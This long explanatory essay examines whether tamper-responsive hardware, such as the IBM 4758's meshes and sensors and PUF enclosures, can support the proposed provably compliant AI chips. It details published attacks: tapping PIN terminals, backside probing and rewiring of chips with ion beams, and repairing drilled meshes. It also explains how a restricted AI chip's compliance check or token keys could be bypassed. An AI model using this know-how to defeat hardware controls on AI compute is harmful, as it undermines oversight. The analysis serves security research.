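# Tamper-responsive hardware and key erasure as a basis for provably compliant chips

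## Tamper-responsive hardware and the argument that rests on it

Tamper-responsive hardware is electronic equipment that detects attempts to open it and responds automatically, usually by erasing the secrets inside. The best documented example is the IBM 4758, a server card that IBM began to sell in August 1997. A sheet of fine conducting lines wraps its electronics, and hard resin covers the sheet. A drill bit that enters the case breaks a line or shorts two of them together, which changes the sheet's electrical resistance. A circuit on the card then cuts the power to the small memory that holds the card's cryptographic keys and connects the memory's supply pin to ground, which erases the keys within moments.

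Steve Weingart, one of the card's designers, describes this arrangement in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000). Sensors for voltage, temperature and radiation trigger the same erasure, because cold and X-rays can make a memory chip keep its contents after it loses power. According to Tech Monitor, the 4758 was the first product to reach Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. *Certificate #4079* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists a descendant, the IBM 4769, at the same level, though NIST has since moved that certificate to its historical list.

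IBM's engineers call the 4758 a secure coprocessor, a small computer in a protective enclosure, built to keep its secrets from someone who physically holds it. In *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith and Weingart (1998) use electronic cash to explain why such a device is needed. A wallet program stores a private key and a balance on a device in the owner's home, and the owner would profit from raising the balance. For the money to have value, the device must destroy the key when physically attacked and let only the cash program change the balance.

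Banks had earlier adopted a similar device for a narrower purpose, protecting customers' PINs. Bankers had concluded that commercial operating systems would not protect PINs, particularly from the banks' own staff. In the 1970s, Mikhail Atalla had the idea of managing them in a black box, as Ross Anderson recounts in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*. This led to the hardware security module (HSM), which stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without releasing them. In early HSMs, the power supply to the key memory ran through switches under the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. Maintenance crews wiped the keys each time they changed the batteries, and the bank's custodians loaded them again afterwards. The 4758 is also an HSM, but customers can run their own programs on it.

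Erasing a small memory can protect a much larger one. Smith and Weingart point out that a program can encrypt its data, store the ciphertext in ordinary flash memory or on the server's disk, and keep only the key in the protected memory. Once the key is erased, the ciphertext is useless to anyone who finds it. However, the erasure does not change the contents of flash or read-only memory, or the circuits.

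### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

Tamper resistance makes entry slow and difficult. Weingart compares it to a bank vault and gives the thick steel housing of a cash machine as the typical example, but adds that thieves had recently begun towing away the whole machine. If a device has only tamper resistance, its owner may also never learn of a break-in that leaves no obvious damage.

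Tamper-evident hardware shows traces of physical interference that a later inspection can find. One example is paint containing tiny capsules of a second colour, which bleeds when someone scratches the paint. Such measures do not prevent tampering, and they help only if someone inspects the device. Smith and Weingart chose not to rely on them for the 4758 because the people who depend on a card may be far away from it, with no trusted witness present. The two engineers also feared that a dedicated attacker could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts.

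Tamper detection means sensing an intrusion while it happens, and tamper response is the automatic action that follows. Weingart compares this to a burglar alarm, which may only need to make a noise if guards are close by. An isolated device cannot count on guards, so its designers make it erase its secrets, which engineers call zeroization. The secure boundary is the physical surface that encloses the secrets and where the sensors must detect an intrusion. Many writers also use "tamper resistance" loosely for all of this, as in Anderson's chapter title.

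### Keys, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic key is a number, usually between a hundred and a few thousand bits long, that controls a calculation. In encryption, the key turns ciphertext back into readable data. For a digital signature, the signer generates two related numbers. The private key produces a signature on a message, and the public key, which the signer publishes, lets anyone check it. If someone alters a single character of the message, the check fails. But someone who copies the private key can produce signatures that no check can distinguish from the owner's.

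Attestation is a signed statement by a device about what it is and what software it runs. In a typical scheme, the manufacturer certifies the device's public key, and the private key never leaves the secure boundary. A remote verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs the number together with a description of its software, and the verifier checks the signature.

Smith and Weingart insisted on both parts of that statement. Otherwise, a cheat could create money by running the wallet program on an ordinary PC and passing the PC off as a secure card, or by running a doctored wallet program on a genuine card.

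Key erasure lets attestation cover the physical state of the device. If opening the enclosure always destroys the private key, and nobody can get the key in any other way, then a valid signature shows that nobody has opened the enclosure. A bank can check this remotely by verifying the signature.

### Threat models and proofs

Whether that inference holds depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed able and unable to do. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* reproduces a simple classification of attackers that IBM proposed in 1991. It runs from clever outsiders with moderately sophisticated equipment, through knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and good instruments, to funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists. IBM designed the 4758 to stop funded organisations. Anderson considers the ranking a bit dated, since outsiders can now rent equipment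 that once distinguished the top class.

Confidence that a device meets its threat model also comes in degrees. A test checks a system's results on particular inputs. A formal proof derives a statement about all inputs from stated definitions and axioms, and a computer can check each step.

Addition shows how proof differs from testing. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2^64 pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a tester who tried a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years to get through them. A proof can cover numbers of every length in two steps. It establishes that the program gets the lowest digit and its carry right, and then that if the program is right up to any given digit, it is also right at the next. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark (2023) described how he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automatic method to turn what the network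 had learned into a Python program, and then proved with the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

Formal verification produces a machine-checkable proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. The definition of the programming language supplies most of the model for a program, but for a physical device under attack, someone must first describe mathematically how the device behaves and what the attacker can do to it.

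### The 2023 proposal

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who heads the research organisation Beneficial AI Research, want guarantees of this strength for the machines that run AI. They worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities at or above the human level, might act against people or serve someone who wants to do harm. They think training an AI to behave well is valuable but inadequate against an adversary, because model weights leak and anyone can alter an open model and run it on whatever hardware they can get. They would therefore build restrictions into the hardware.

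The proposal relies on provably compliant hardware, which is physical hardware governed by a provable contract. A provable contract uses secure hardware to check that an action complies with a formal specification before the action goes ahead. Provable contracts generalise blockchain "smart contracts", which are programs that carry out a transaction when set conditions hold.

Under this scheme, a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI, would run only proof-carrying code. Such code, an idea George Necula introduced in the 1990s, comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it satisfies the specification. The chip would only have to check the proof, not find it, and a proof checker for the Metamath system takes about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the result to a law of nature, saying the chip could no more run non-compliant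 code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. In the 2023 talk, Tegmark likewise asked for harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, and said he did not mean "provable" in the sense of persuading a judge.

The proposal uses keys in several places. A contract may check cryptographic signatures as well as proofs. The paper also describes GPUs that need a "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens, to keep working. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them across its machines. If the tokens expired quickly, the issuer could shut down every dependent AI system by halting the supply.

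Tegmark and Omohundro don't specify the cryptography of the drip, but a natural design would use two keys. The chip would hold the regulator's public key, which is not secret, to check that a token is genuine, and a private key of its own, to show the regulator that the request comes from a restricted chip. Someone who could open the chip unnoticed could then get around the restriction in two ways. They could read out the private key and install it in an unrestricted machine that poses as the chip. Or they could change the checking logic, or replace the regulator's public key with their own, so that the chip accepts tokens they have made.

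The proposal relies on tamper response to defend against someone who has physical possession of the chip. The main text covers it in a few lines. Tegmark and Omohundro note that many groups are developing tamperproof chips and shielded devices with sensors, and that a device can delete its keys when someone tampers with it. They cite Wikipedia's articles on tamperproofing and zeroisation for the existing technology. They also mention Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's SGX, which are protected areas within ordinary commercial processors.

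The appendix is more explicit about how much remains to be done. Creating provable formal models of tamper detection is one of its challenge problems for researchers (Section 9.9). The section describes the hardware that checks proofs as the core of the system's security, and expresses hope for a design "provably safe against specified levels of attack". A few sentences later, it raises the target to "proofs of detection of *every* physically possible attack". A proof that meets the first target can start from a list of what the attacker is able to do, whereas one that meets the second must cover any attack that physics allows.

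The same section sketches a device with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. A precise contract would state when the device should warn the wider network and when it should delete sensitive data. Fuses or other destructive parts might disable the hardware outright. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that self-destruction gives attackers a way to put equipment out of service. They want the network as a whole to survive such losses. The next challenge they list is that an attacker may feed a sensor false readings.

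Tegmark and Omohundro have both since put more weight on software. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported on AI systems that write programs along with proofs of correctness, with success rates of 82% in Dafny and 27% in the proof language Lean. He did not mention tamper detection. Omohundro's later essay, *Regulating AGI*, still proposes running provable contracts on secure hardware or blockchains. It notes that guards and fences protect large data centres, but that devices in an adversary's possession are much harder to secure. It therefore recommends attention to designs that need only some of the hardware to be trustworthy. Yet in a 2024 comment on *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, Omohundro had called "a provably unbreakable hardware layer" a precondition for social contracts that everyone can absolutely trust.

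Less ambitious schemes also depend on this mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes AI chips that would operate only under a licence, but it doesn't require proof that the chips are secure. It describes robust anti-tamper techniques as essential and as an open challenge, and notes that attackers may include states.

### Five premises

Tegmark and Omohundro do not explain step by step how key erasure leads to a compliant chip. They need to show that nobody can make the chip run a forbidden computation, even with physical possession of it and unlimited time. Inferring this from tamper response requires five premises.

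1. The device detects every physical attack that could reach the keys or the checking logic. "Every" covers methods that nobody had thought of when the designers chose the sensors. The checking logic belongs in the premise because an attacker who rewires the check has no need to steal a key.

2. Erasure finishes before the attacker can read anything, and leaves nothing readable. The alarm starts a race between the erasing circuit and the intruder. The circuit has to win even if the intruder has prepared the device beforehand, for instance by freezing it, and the memory must keep no trace that a laboratory could recover later.

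3. An intact device never gives up or misuses its keys through its ordinary interface. An HSM answers requests all day, and a GPU accepts programs and data from its owner. If some sequence of legitimate commands, or the power the chip draws while it calculates, reveals a key, then the enclosure stays closed and no alarm sounds. Misuse counts as well as disclosure, since a device that signs a false attestation has done the attacker's work with the key still safely inside.

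4. Nobody can use a chip that has lost its keys for what the rules forbid. In a bank's HSM the keys are the valuables, so a wiped module is worth little to a thief. The owner of a restricted GPU wants its arithmetic, and the circuits that multiply numbers are still there after the keys have gone. The premise therefore requires that those circuits cannot do useful work without the keys, or that the response disables them too.

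5. Engineers can prove premises 1 to 4, and do not have to rest them on tests alone. A laboratory that attacks a device and fails has learned about the attacks it tried. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that tests can show the presence of problems and never their absence, and they argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a sufficiently capable AGI may find. The proof has to cover the sensors, the erasing circuit, the interface and the arithmetic units as physical objects, along with the programs that run on them.

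## How meshes and sensors detect intrusion, and how they have been bypassed

Premise 1 requires a device to detect every physical attack that could reach its keys or its checking logic. The IBM 4758 is a good test case for this premise because its designers published an explanation of what each part of the enclosure does. They built on several earlier generations of IBM hardware, including Citadel, a prototype that put a general-purpose computer inside a tamper-responsive package.

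Smith and Weingart alternated barriers with sensors because they did not think any affordable barrier would withstand the attackers they had in mind. Each barrier makes entry difficult enough that an intruder is likely to disturb a sensor.

### The layers of the 4758

The card's outermost protection is a grounded metal shield. It weakens the electromagnetic signals that leak from the electronics, which an eavesdropper could otherwise record, and keeps outside interference from disturbing the circuits.

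The mesh is embedded in the hard resin under the shield and has several layers of conducting lines. A monitoring circuit detects a broken line, a short between two lines, a change in conductivity, or an accidental connection between layers.

This catches careless drilling, but a skilled attacker would try to cut the lines without interrupting the current. They would strip away the resin, expose the lines, and connect a jumper wire around the planned entry point before cutting. To make this difficult, IBM made the lines from a non-metallic material that closely resembles the resin, so the lines are hard to find and whatever removes the resin is likely to damage them too.

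Several layers also force the attacker to repeat the work, while the layers already passed may still be active. If an attacker has a hypothetical one in ten chance of getting through each layer without an alarm, three layers cut the chance to one in a thousand, provided that success at one layer does not help at the next. But an attacker who has found a reliable method can use it on all three, so extra layers protect best against attempts that depend on luck.

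A device needs wires that lead outside the mesh, and an ordinary connector would leave an opening in it. IBM folded the mesh around the electronics like gift wrap and ran a thin, flexible cable out between the folds.

An attacker might instead switch the card off before opening it, so the monitoring circuit runs all the time. The same battery powers the circuit and the key memory when the host computer supplies no power. Removing the battery erases the keys.

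Such a package was hard to manufacture in quantity. Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999), in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, recall that setting up a production line raised tasks at least as complex as the design. IBM also sold a Model 13, listed in its security policy for the 4758 Model 2 (IBM, 2000), with the same basic hardware as the original card but weaker tamper detection, which earned only Level 3. Buyers therefore need a 4758's model number to know how well it detects intrusion.

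### Sensors for temperature, radiation, voltage and clock signals

The mesh cannot protect the keys if an attacker can stop the erasure from working. An attacker could chill the card until its memory would keep the keys without power, then drill through the mesh and read them despite the alarm. The 4758's temperature sensor therefore triggers erasure when the card cools below a preset level, while the memory is still warm enough to lose its contents. The radiation sensor guards against attackers who use ionising radiation to make the memory retain the keys.

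An overheated processor makes errors, and an error at the right moment can cause it to skip a security check. The card stops its processor by holding it in reset when the temperature exceeds the operating limit. If the temperature also exceeds the higher limit for safe storage, the card treats the heat as an attack and erases the keys.

Attackers can also cause errors through the power supply. When the voltage falls too low for reliable operation, the card again holds the processor in reset rather than treating this as tampering, because the voltage drops whenever someone switches off the computer. The card does treat a voltage above the upper limit as tampering. An irregular clock signal can also disrupt a processor, so the card uses phase-locked loops, circuits that produce a steady clock and prevent missing or extra pulses from reaching the processor.

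IBM (2021) published the thresholds for the IBM 4769, the 4758's descendant. Mild deviations stop the module until conditions return to normal, while severe ones erase its secrets and permanently disable it.

| What the module measures | Stops until conditions return to normal | Erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | below 0°C or above 83°C | below −38°C or above 90°C |
| 5-volt supply | below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | above 6.28 V |
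| 3.3-volt supply | no threshold listed | above 4.2 V |
| Battery | no threshold listed | below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
| Mesh | no threshold listed | any break or short detected |

Trying to change the configuration of the tamper controller's software also erases the secrets. The 4769's list of triggers does not include radiation, which the 4758 detected.

Each number in the last column depends on a judgement about physics. Erasing the keys at −38°C is enough only if the memory reliably loses its data at every warmer temperature. If an attacker found a way to make it retain data at −20°C, the keys would survive the alarm even though the sensor worked as designed.

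The sensors also trigger key erasure when nobody is attacking. Cold storage or a botched battery change will wipe a 4758. Smith and Weingart consider such accidents arguably inevitable, because a device cannot easily delay its response until an attack has succeeded or failed. Each card generates its own keys internally at the factory, so that nobody can modify it before it holds secrets that tampering would erase. Every card must therefore stay within its safe temperature range during shipping and storage.

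Accidental erasure would be costly in a data centre full of AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes secure enclosures for such chips and lists infrequent false alarms among its design goals. That goal is in tension with premise 1, because a more sensitive detector catches subtler attacks but also raises more false alarms.

### The smallest hole a mesh can detect

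The gaps between a mesh's lines, or traces, limit what it can detect. Suppose a mesh has a single layer of straight parallel traces. Each trace and each gap is 100 micrometres wide, roughly the thickness of a human hair, so the pattern repeats every 200 micrometres. An attacker drills straight down at a random spot with a round bit.

The bit severs a trace only if the hole covers the trace's full width. For a bit of diameter *d* micrometres, this happens when the centre of the hole lands within (*d* − 100)/2 of the trace's centre line. The bit therefore has a target strip *d* − 100 micrometres wide in every 200, which gives these chances:

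| Drill diameter | Chance of severing a trace | Chance of touching no trace |
|---|---|---|
| 50 micrometres | 0 | 1 in 4 |
| 150 micrometres | 1 in 4 | 0 |
| 250 micrometres | 3 in 4 | 0 |
| 300 micrometres | certain | 0 |

A 250-micrometre drill bit centred on the gap between two traces cuts 75 micrometres into each. The remaining 25 micrometres of each trace still conducts. A metal bit would bridge the traces and cause a short that the monitoring circuit could detect, but a non-conductive one would not.

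A hole through a single layer is certain to sever a trace only if it is at least 2*w* + *g* across, where *w* is the trace width and *g* is the gap width. The odds in the table assume that the attacker drills at random. An attacker who can locate the traces will choose the best spot, so only the 2*w* + *g* threshold applies. The 4758 makes the traces harder to locate because its lines are hard to tell from the resin.

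The traces of a second layer, shifted sideways by 100 micrometres, cover the gaps in the first. Every spot is then within 50 micrometres of the centre line of some trace, so any hole at least 200 micrometres wide is certain to sever one. Further layers with smaller shifts bring this minimum width closer to 100 micrometres, but never below it, because a hole narrower than a trace cannot cut all the way across it.

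The monitoring circuit could try to detect a partial cut by measuring the change in resistance. A 50-micrometre hole through the middle of a trace adds roughly as much resistance as another 50 micrometres of trace would, which is an increase of 0.005% if the trace is a metre long. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so warming a copper trace by little more than a hundredth of a degree would have the same effect. A designer can cancel most of this drift by comparing traces that warm up together, but some noise always remains, and the alarm threshold has to be set above it.

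Finer traces lower the limit but do not remove it, so every mesh has a smallest hole that it can reliably detect. The designer chooses that size by judging what tools an attacker will have and how small a hole would be useful to them. For the 4758, IBM had to agree on the largest permissible undetected hole with the testing laboratory and NIST. A mesh can therefore satisfy premise 1 only for intrusions above a certain size, although the premise covers intrusions of any size.

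### PIN terminals that protected the wrong secrets

A mesh can also work as designed but leave valuable data outside it. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson reported attacks on two of the PIN terminals most widely used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. A customer inserts a bank card into the terminal and types a PIN, which the card's chip checks.

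Both terminals had passed Visa's security evaluation. A terminal could pass in several ways, for example if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or if planting a PIN-stealing device would take more than ten hours. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international framework for testing products against stated security requirements. The requirements for the Ingenico came from APACS, the British banks' trade association, and required the terminal to resist the addition of any PIN-tapping device.

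The Ingenico was fairly well defended. A switch detected when the case was opened, and four contacts detected when the keypad panel was removed. The designers surrounded the contacts with a ring connected to the battery, presumably to stop an attacker from defeating the contacts by injecting a conductive liquid. A sensor mesh filled a whole layer of the circuit board to detect drilling from behind, and a second mesh and resin enclosed the processor. The Dione had no protection against drilling from behind, but resin enclosed its processor and keypad together.

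These measures protected the cryptographic keys reasonably well. But the wire between the bank card and the terminal's processor ran outside the best-protected area, and in Britain it carried the PIN unencrypted. It also carried a copy of the data on the card's magnetic strip. With both, a thief could make a counterfeit card and withdraw cash wherever machines still accepted the strip.

Drimer and colleagues bought the terminals online for less than $20 each. On the Ingenico, they reached the wire with a bent paperclip through an opening the designers had left in the circuit board, inside a compartment for optional cards. On the Dione, they drilled a small hole and inserted a needle. A small circuit board and a laptop recorded the data. After some practice, they could attach the tap in minutes. They repeated the attack for the BBC programme *Newsnight* on a terminal from a London shop, and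 captured a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection.

Better sensors on the same wire might not have helped much, because a good probe draws so little current that the terminal can barely detect it. The researchers also described an attack they had not yet built, in which a very thin circuit sits inside the card slot between the card and the reader's contacts. It would bypass all the tamper protection, because the slot has to be open for customers to use it.

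Encrypting the PIN in the terminal so that only the card can read it would protect it on that wire more effectively than a sensor, and would make the sensor unnecessary. British banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not do the necessary calculation. Even with better cards, an attacker who could alter messages on the wire might make the terminal treat the card as unable to support encryption. Eight of the 15 cards that the researchers examined were vulnerable to this attack because they did not sign the list of methods they supported.

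The designers had assumed that protecting the processor and the keys would protect everything that mattered. Drimer and colleagues trace the mistake to the way the industry divides its work. An insider who had helped design a closely related product told them that each module met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had explained to the designers how it fitted into the security of the whole system. The payment system's core specifications ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing, and neither contained a single account of the overall security design. The researchers recommend a short document that states, for each protective boundary, what data crosses it and what each side relies on the other to guarantee.

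Premise 1 has the same problem, because before engineers can place a mesh, they have to know every wire on which an attacker could read a secret or change a decision. If they miss one, an attacker can use it without triggering a sensor.

### Through the back of the chip

Chips can have their own meshes. A chip is a thin piece of silicon with transistors on its front surface and layers of metal wiring above them. According to Dmitry Nedospasov, then a doctoral student in Berlin, a smart-card maker's most secure product is something like an ordinary SIM-card chip with about three more layers of metal on top. Those layers carry signals that change if a needle or a cutting beam disturbs the metal. Some chips also have light sensors beneath the mesh, where it should always be dark.

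Nedospasov gave this account in a 2013 talk, transcribed by C3Subtitles, that also covered his work with colleagues on attacks through the back of the chip. *Breaking and entering through the silicon* (Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues, 2013) presented one such attack. The chips had no mesh or sensors on that side.

Designers had concentrated on the front because the wiring is there and the back looks harder to get through. An attacker has to get through about 10 micrometres of material to reach the transistors from the front, and about 300 micrometres of silicon from the back. But the silicon at the back contains no circuits, so an attacker can grind most of it away without breaking anything. Nedospasov said that most chips still work with only about 10 micrometres left, although they may run a little warmer.

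The researchers polished the back of the chip until it was about 25 micrometres thick and used an infrared camera to see the circuitry through the remaining silicon, which is transparent to infrared light. They then cut a path to a single wire and added a metal contact large enough for a probing needle. They did this with a focused ion beam, which directs charged atoms at a surface and, with suitable gases, removes or deposits material with nanometre precision.

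Encrypting the chip's memory does not stop this attack, because the chip has to decrypt data before computing with it, and the attacker places the needle on a wire that carries the decrypted data. The beam can also cut and join wires. The researchers used it to separate two wires they had accidentally shorted together. An attacker with that ability could in principle rewire a compliance check without extracting the keys.

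Other attacks from the back never touch the wiring. Transistors occasionally emit a photon as they switch, so an infrared camera can record which parts of the chip are active. The light is so faint that the chip has to repeat an operation millions of times for the camera to produce a clear picture. The researchers also scanned memory cells with a laser, while keeping the chip's voltage too low for it to run but high enough for it to retain its data. Cells that held a one responded differently to the laser from cells that held a zero. The researchers began to make out stored data this way, but did not go on to extract a complete set of keys.

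Attackers can use the same tools that chip companies use to find faults in their own products. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, writing for ASM International, say the latest of these tools cost millions of dollars, more than an ordinary hacker would pay. They point out, however, that commercial laboratories rent out such equipment by the hour and that attackers may also be able to get access through universities. Because chip companies need the tools, they will keep improving as chips do.

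Like smart cards, large processors often have an exposed back, because their makers mount them face down with the bare silicon facing up. Nedospasov noted that this makes the attack easier, because an attacker may be able to polish the chip without taking it off its circuit board. Front-side protections can also be bypassed. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, demonstrated this on a chip from Infineon.

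### Sensors for the back, and for the space inside a case

Amini (2021) wrote in *A Structure for Protection of Security-Sensitive ICs against Attacks through Silicon Backside* that chips still lacked affordable protection on the back eight years after Helfmeier's paper. An electrical mesh there would need connections to the circuits on the front, and there was no cheap way to make them. Amini therefore designed a sensor that uses light.

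A thin film covers the back of the chip. Inside the chip, a small junction between two types of silicon emits infrared light towards the film, and other junctions measure the reflected light. How much the film reflects depends on the angle, so the measurements form a signature of the intact film. If an attacker removes the film, the signature changes and the chip can destroy its secrets. The film is also opaque to infrared, so it blocks infrared cameras and lasers.

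Amini made two versions of the film, one from indium tin oxide and silver and the other from titanium and its oxide. The current in the detectors differed measurably between chips with and without the film, so a chip can detect the removal of the whole film. But an attacker with a focused ion beam needs only a tiny opening, so the important figure is the smallest hole that changes the current by more than its normal variation. Amini concludes that the method could become a comprehensive defence with further work to optimise its critical parameters.

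Designers can also put a second barrier around the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that building the secure enclosure into an AI chip would give an attacker less to target, but that a larger enclosure may still be needed to keep tools away from the chip's surface. The attacks from the back all begin with a chip on a laboratory bench. An attacker facing the same chip inside a wrapped, monitored enclosure would first have to get past the outer mesh without triggering erasure.

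Radio waves can monitor the whole space inside a case. A transmitter sends a signal that bounces off the walls and components, and a receiver records the pattern of reflections. A needle pushed through the wall changes the pattern. Because nothing has to wrap tightly around the electronics, such a sensor could cover an entire server. But fans, vibration and warming components also change the reflections, and the receiver can detect a needle only if its effect is larger than all of these. This limits how small a hole the sensor can detect.

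Another approach is to spin the mesh around the electronics. To drill between two traces or connect a jumper wire across one, an attacker has to hold a tool over a single spot, which is very difficult on a surface that turns many times a second. An accelerometer on the moving part can raise the alarm if someone slows it down. The electronics inside still need power and data, though, and the cables have to pass through a part that does not spin, such as a hollow axle. An attacker would probably try that part first, just as the cable between the folds is an obvious place to examine on the 4758.

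### The record of Level 4 enclosures

Neither the PIN terminals nor the chips on the bench had a Level 4 enclosure, so their defeat does not show that anyone can get into a 4758. The evidence that the card resists attack comes mainly from people who tried to break it before it was widely used. In 1998 Smith and Weingart reported that they had been unable to defeat their own protection. The card received its Level 4 certificate that November, which required it to resist every physical attack the testing laboratory attempted.

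Given these results, a cheap, simple attack is unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of what a well-funded state could do in private. Public research on such devices is also expensive, because a failed attempt can erase the keys and permanently disable the device, which the researcher must then replace. The Cambridge group could afford to experiment on terminals that cost less than $20.

Attackers who succeed may also have good reasons to keep quiet. Nedospasov's talk included an extract from a BBC documentary about the smart card that the French company Canal Plus used for pay television. Canal Plus had openly called its system unhackable, but according to the documentary, a competitor's laboratory broke into the card and obtained the company's commercial secrets. A company that does this has no interest in publishing its method, and neither does an intelligence agency. A lack of published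 successful attacks on a Level 4 enclosure would therefore be weak evidence that it could withstand the attackers a restricted AI chip would face.

The 4758's designers, Smith and Weingart, wrote that "no provable tamper-proof system exists", and they expected physical security to remain a race between defenders and attackers. A device that has already left the factory is at a disadvantage because its owner cannot fit a finer mesh without opening it, while an attacker who keeps it for ten years can use whatever tools exist by then.

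## Enclosures whose physical structure generates the key

A battery-backed device such as the 4758 stores a key and has to erase it before an intruder can read it. A device with an enclosure thatMEASURABLY differs from every other can instead compute its key from those differences each time it starts, so it has no stored key to erase while it is off. The small differences arise in manufacturing, and a circuit inside the enclosure measures them. A structure used this way is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). Drilling through it changes the measurements, so the device can no longer compute the key, even if no sensor detected the drilling.

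This also removes the need for a battery. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues point out in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that battery-backed modules usually travel by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs, to avoid accidental erasure, and that the circuit that erases the keys can fail. Immler's group built two prototypes without batteries. *B-TREPID* (2018) describes an envelope that wraps around a whole circuit board. The later design is a cover made with ordinary flexible-circuit technology that aims for security comparable to FIPS 140 Level 3, one level below the 4758.

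### From capacitance to key

The cover is 14 centimetres square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. It has a layer of 16 transmitting electrodes and a layer of 16 receiving electrodes, with a thin plastic film between them and a grounded copper shield on each side. The tracks are 100 micrometres wide and 100 micrometres apart, so by the 2*w* + *g* rule a 300-micrometre hole is certain to sever one.

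The capacitance of two conductors separated by an insulator is the electric charge they store per volt. Each transmitting electrode overlaps each receiving electrode at about 1,800 spots, which together form one sensing node. The cover has 16 × 16 = 256 nodes, each with a capacitance of about 50 picofarads. Uneven etching makes neighbouring nodes differ by up to 132 femtofarads, or about 0.25%, and the key comes entirely from these differences.

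When the device starts, a circuit under the cover first checks every electrode for breaks and shorts. It then drives two neighbouring transmitting electrodes with equal and opposite signals. The two currents cancel at the receiving electrode, except for the part caused by the difference between the two nodes. The 256 nodes therefore give 128 values, which the circuit records on a scale from −10,000 to 10,000 points. The values had a standard deviation of 2,241 points across 115 covers, while the noise in a single reading had a standard deviation of about 130 points. Averaging ten readings cut the noise to 39 points and took about 0.4 seconds for the whole cover.

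A cryptographic key has to be identical every time, so the device must remove the remaining noise. It subtracts the average of each group of values, because a temperature change shifts a whole group together. It then sorts each value into one of 40 intervals, each about 500 points wide. A value near the edge of an interval could easily slip into the next one, so at the factory the device stores each value's distance from the middle of its interval. For example, a value that reads 1,630 at the factory falls in the interval from 1,500 to 2,000, whose middle is 1,750, so the device stores a correction of +120. If the value later reads 1,800, adding 120 gives 1,920, which is still in the right interval. The correction gives every value a margin of 250 points in either direction.

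An error-correcting code corrects the few values that still land in the wrong interval. The resulting key decrypts the firmware and other secrets, which can stay encrypted in ordinary memory while the device is off.

Once the device is running, it holds those secrets unencrypted, and the cover serves to detect tampering. The circuit keeps checking for breaks and shorts. It compares each new reading with the one from start-up and the one just before, and measures the full capacitance of each node. A node that differs from the average by more than 15% triggers erasure.

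With 40 intervals, each value carries about 4.2 bits of information, or roughly 535 bits for the cover. Some intervals are more likely than others, and an attacker would guess those first. Immler and colleagues therefore count only 3.46 bits per value when estimating how much an attacker would have to guess after making a hole in the cover. They left the final error-correcting code, and therefore the length of the final key, to later work.

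### Drilling tests

Immler and colleagues disabled the check for broken electrodes, which would have detected every hole they did not repair, and then drilled into several covers. They counted how many of the 128 values had changed too much to give the original key.

| Hole diameter | Repair | Values changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm, near the start of a transmitting electrode | none | 127 |
| 0.3 mm, in the middle of a transmitting electrode | none | 47 |
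| 5 mm | four electrodes reconnected | 18 |
| 0.3 mm | two electrodes reconnected | 8 |

A 0.3-millimetre hole cuts at least one transmitting and one receiving electrode, which spoils at least 23 values. Each value carries 3.46 bits, so the attacker would have to guess about 80 bits.

Repairing the electrodes after drilling reduced the number of bits an attacker would have to guess. The 5-millimetre hole was wide enough to hold a probe over a chip and record its electromagnetic emissions. After the researchers rejoined the electrodes with very thin copper wire, only 62 bits were left to guess, which they no longer consider infeasible. They had made the repair easier by opening the chip's package beforehand, leaving out the heatsink, and reconnecting the receiving electrodes from the inside before mounting the cover. The repaired 0.3-millimetre hole left about 28 bits, or some 270 million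 guesses, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. The researchers know of no way to exploit a single hole that small, and the measurement of full capacitance still revealed both repairs. But relying on that measurement means the protection comes from an alarm, as in a battery-backed device, rather than from the loss of the key.

The group also tried to read the capacitances without touching the cover. X-ray images showed the mesh clearly, even through the copper shield, but the researchers could not work out the capacitances from them.

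### Error correction also repairs damage

The error-correcting code corrects values that have drifted with age or temperature, but it can also correct values changed by drilling, which helps an attacker.

Suppose five cells of a PUF each give one bit, and at the factory they read 1 0 1 1 0. To protect a key bit of 1, the device writes it five times, as 1 1 1 1 1, and flips each copy whose cell reads 1. It stores the result, 0 1 0 0 1, where anyone may see it. Years later the third cell has drifted, and the cells read 1 0 0 1 0. The device flips each stored bit whose cell now reads 1, which gives 1 1 0 1 1, and takes the majority, 1, as the key bit. This works as long as no more than two cells differ from their factory readings.

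It therefore also recovers the key bit if a drill ruins two cells. An attacker who knows which cells the drill hit can ignore them and recover the key bit from the stored bits and a single surviving cell, even if the drill destroyed four of the five. In general, a code that can correct any *t* errors in unknown places can fill in 2*t* gaps in known places.

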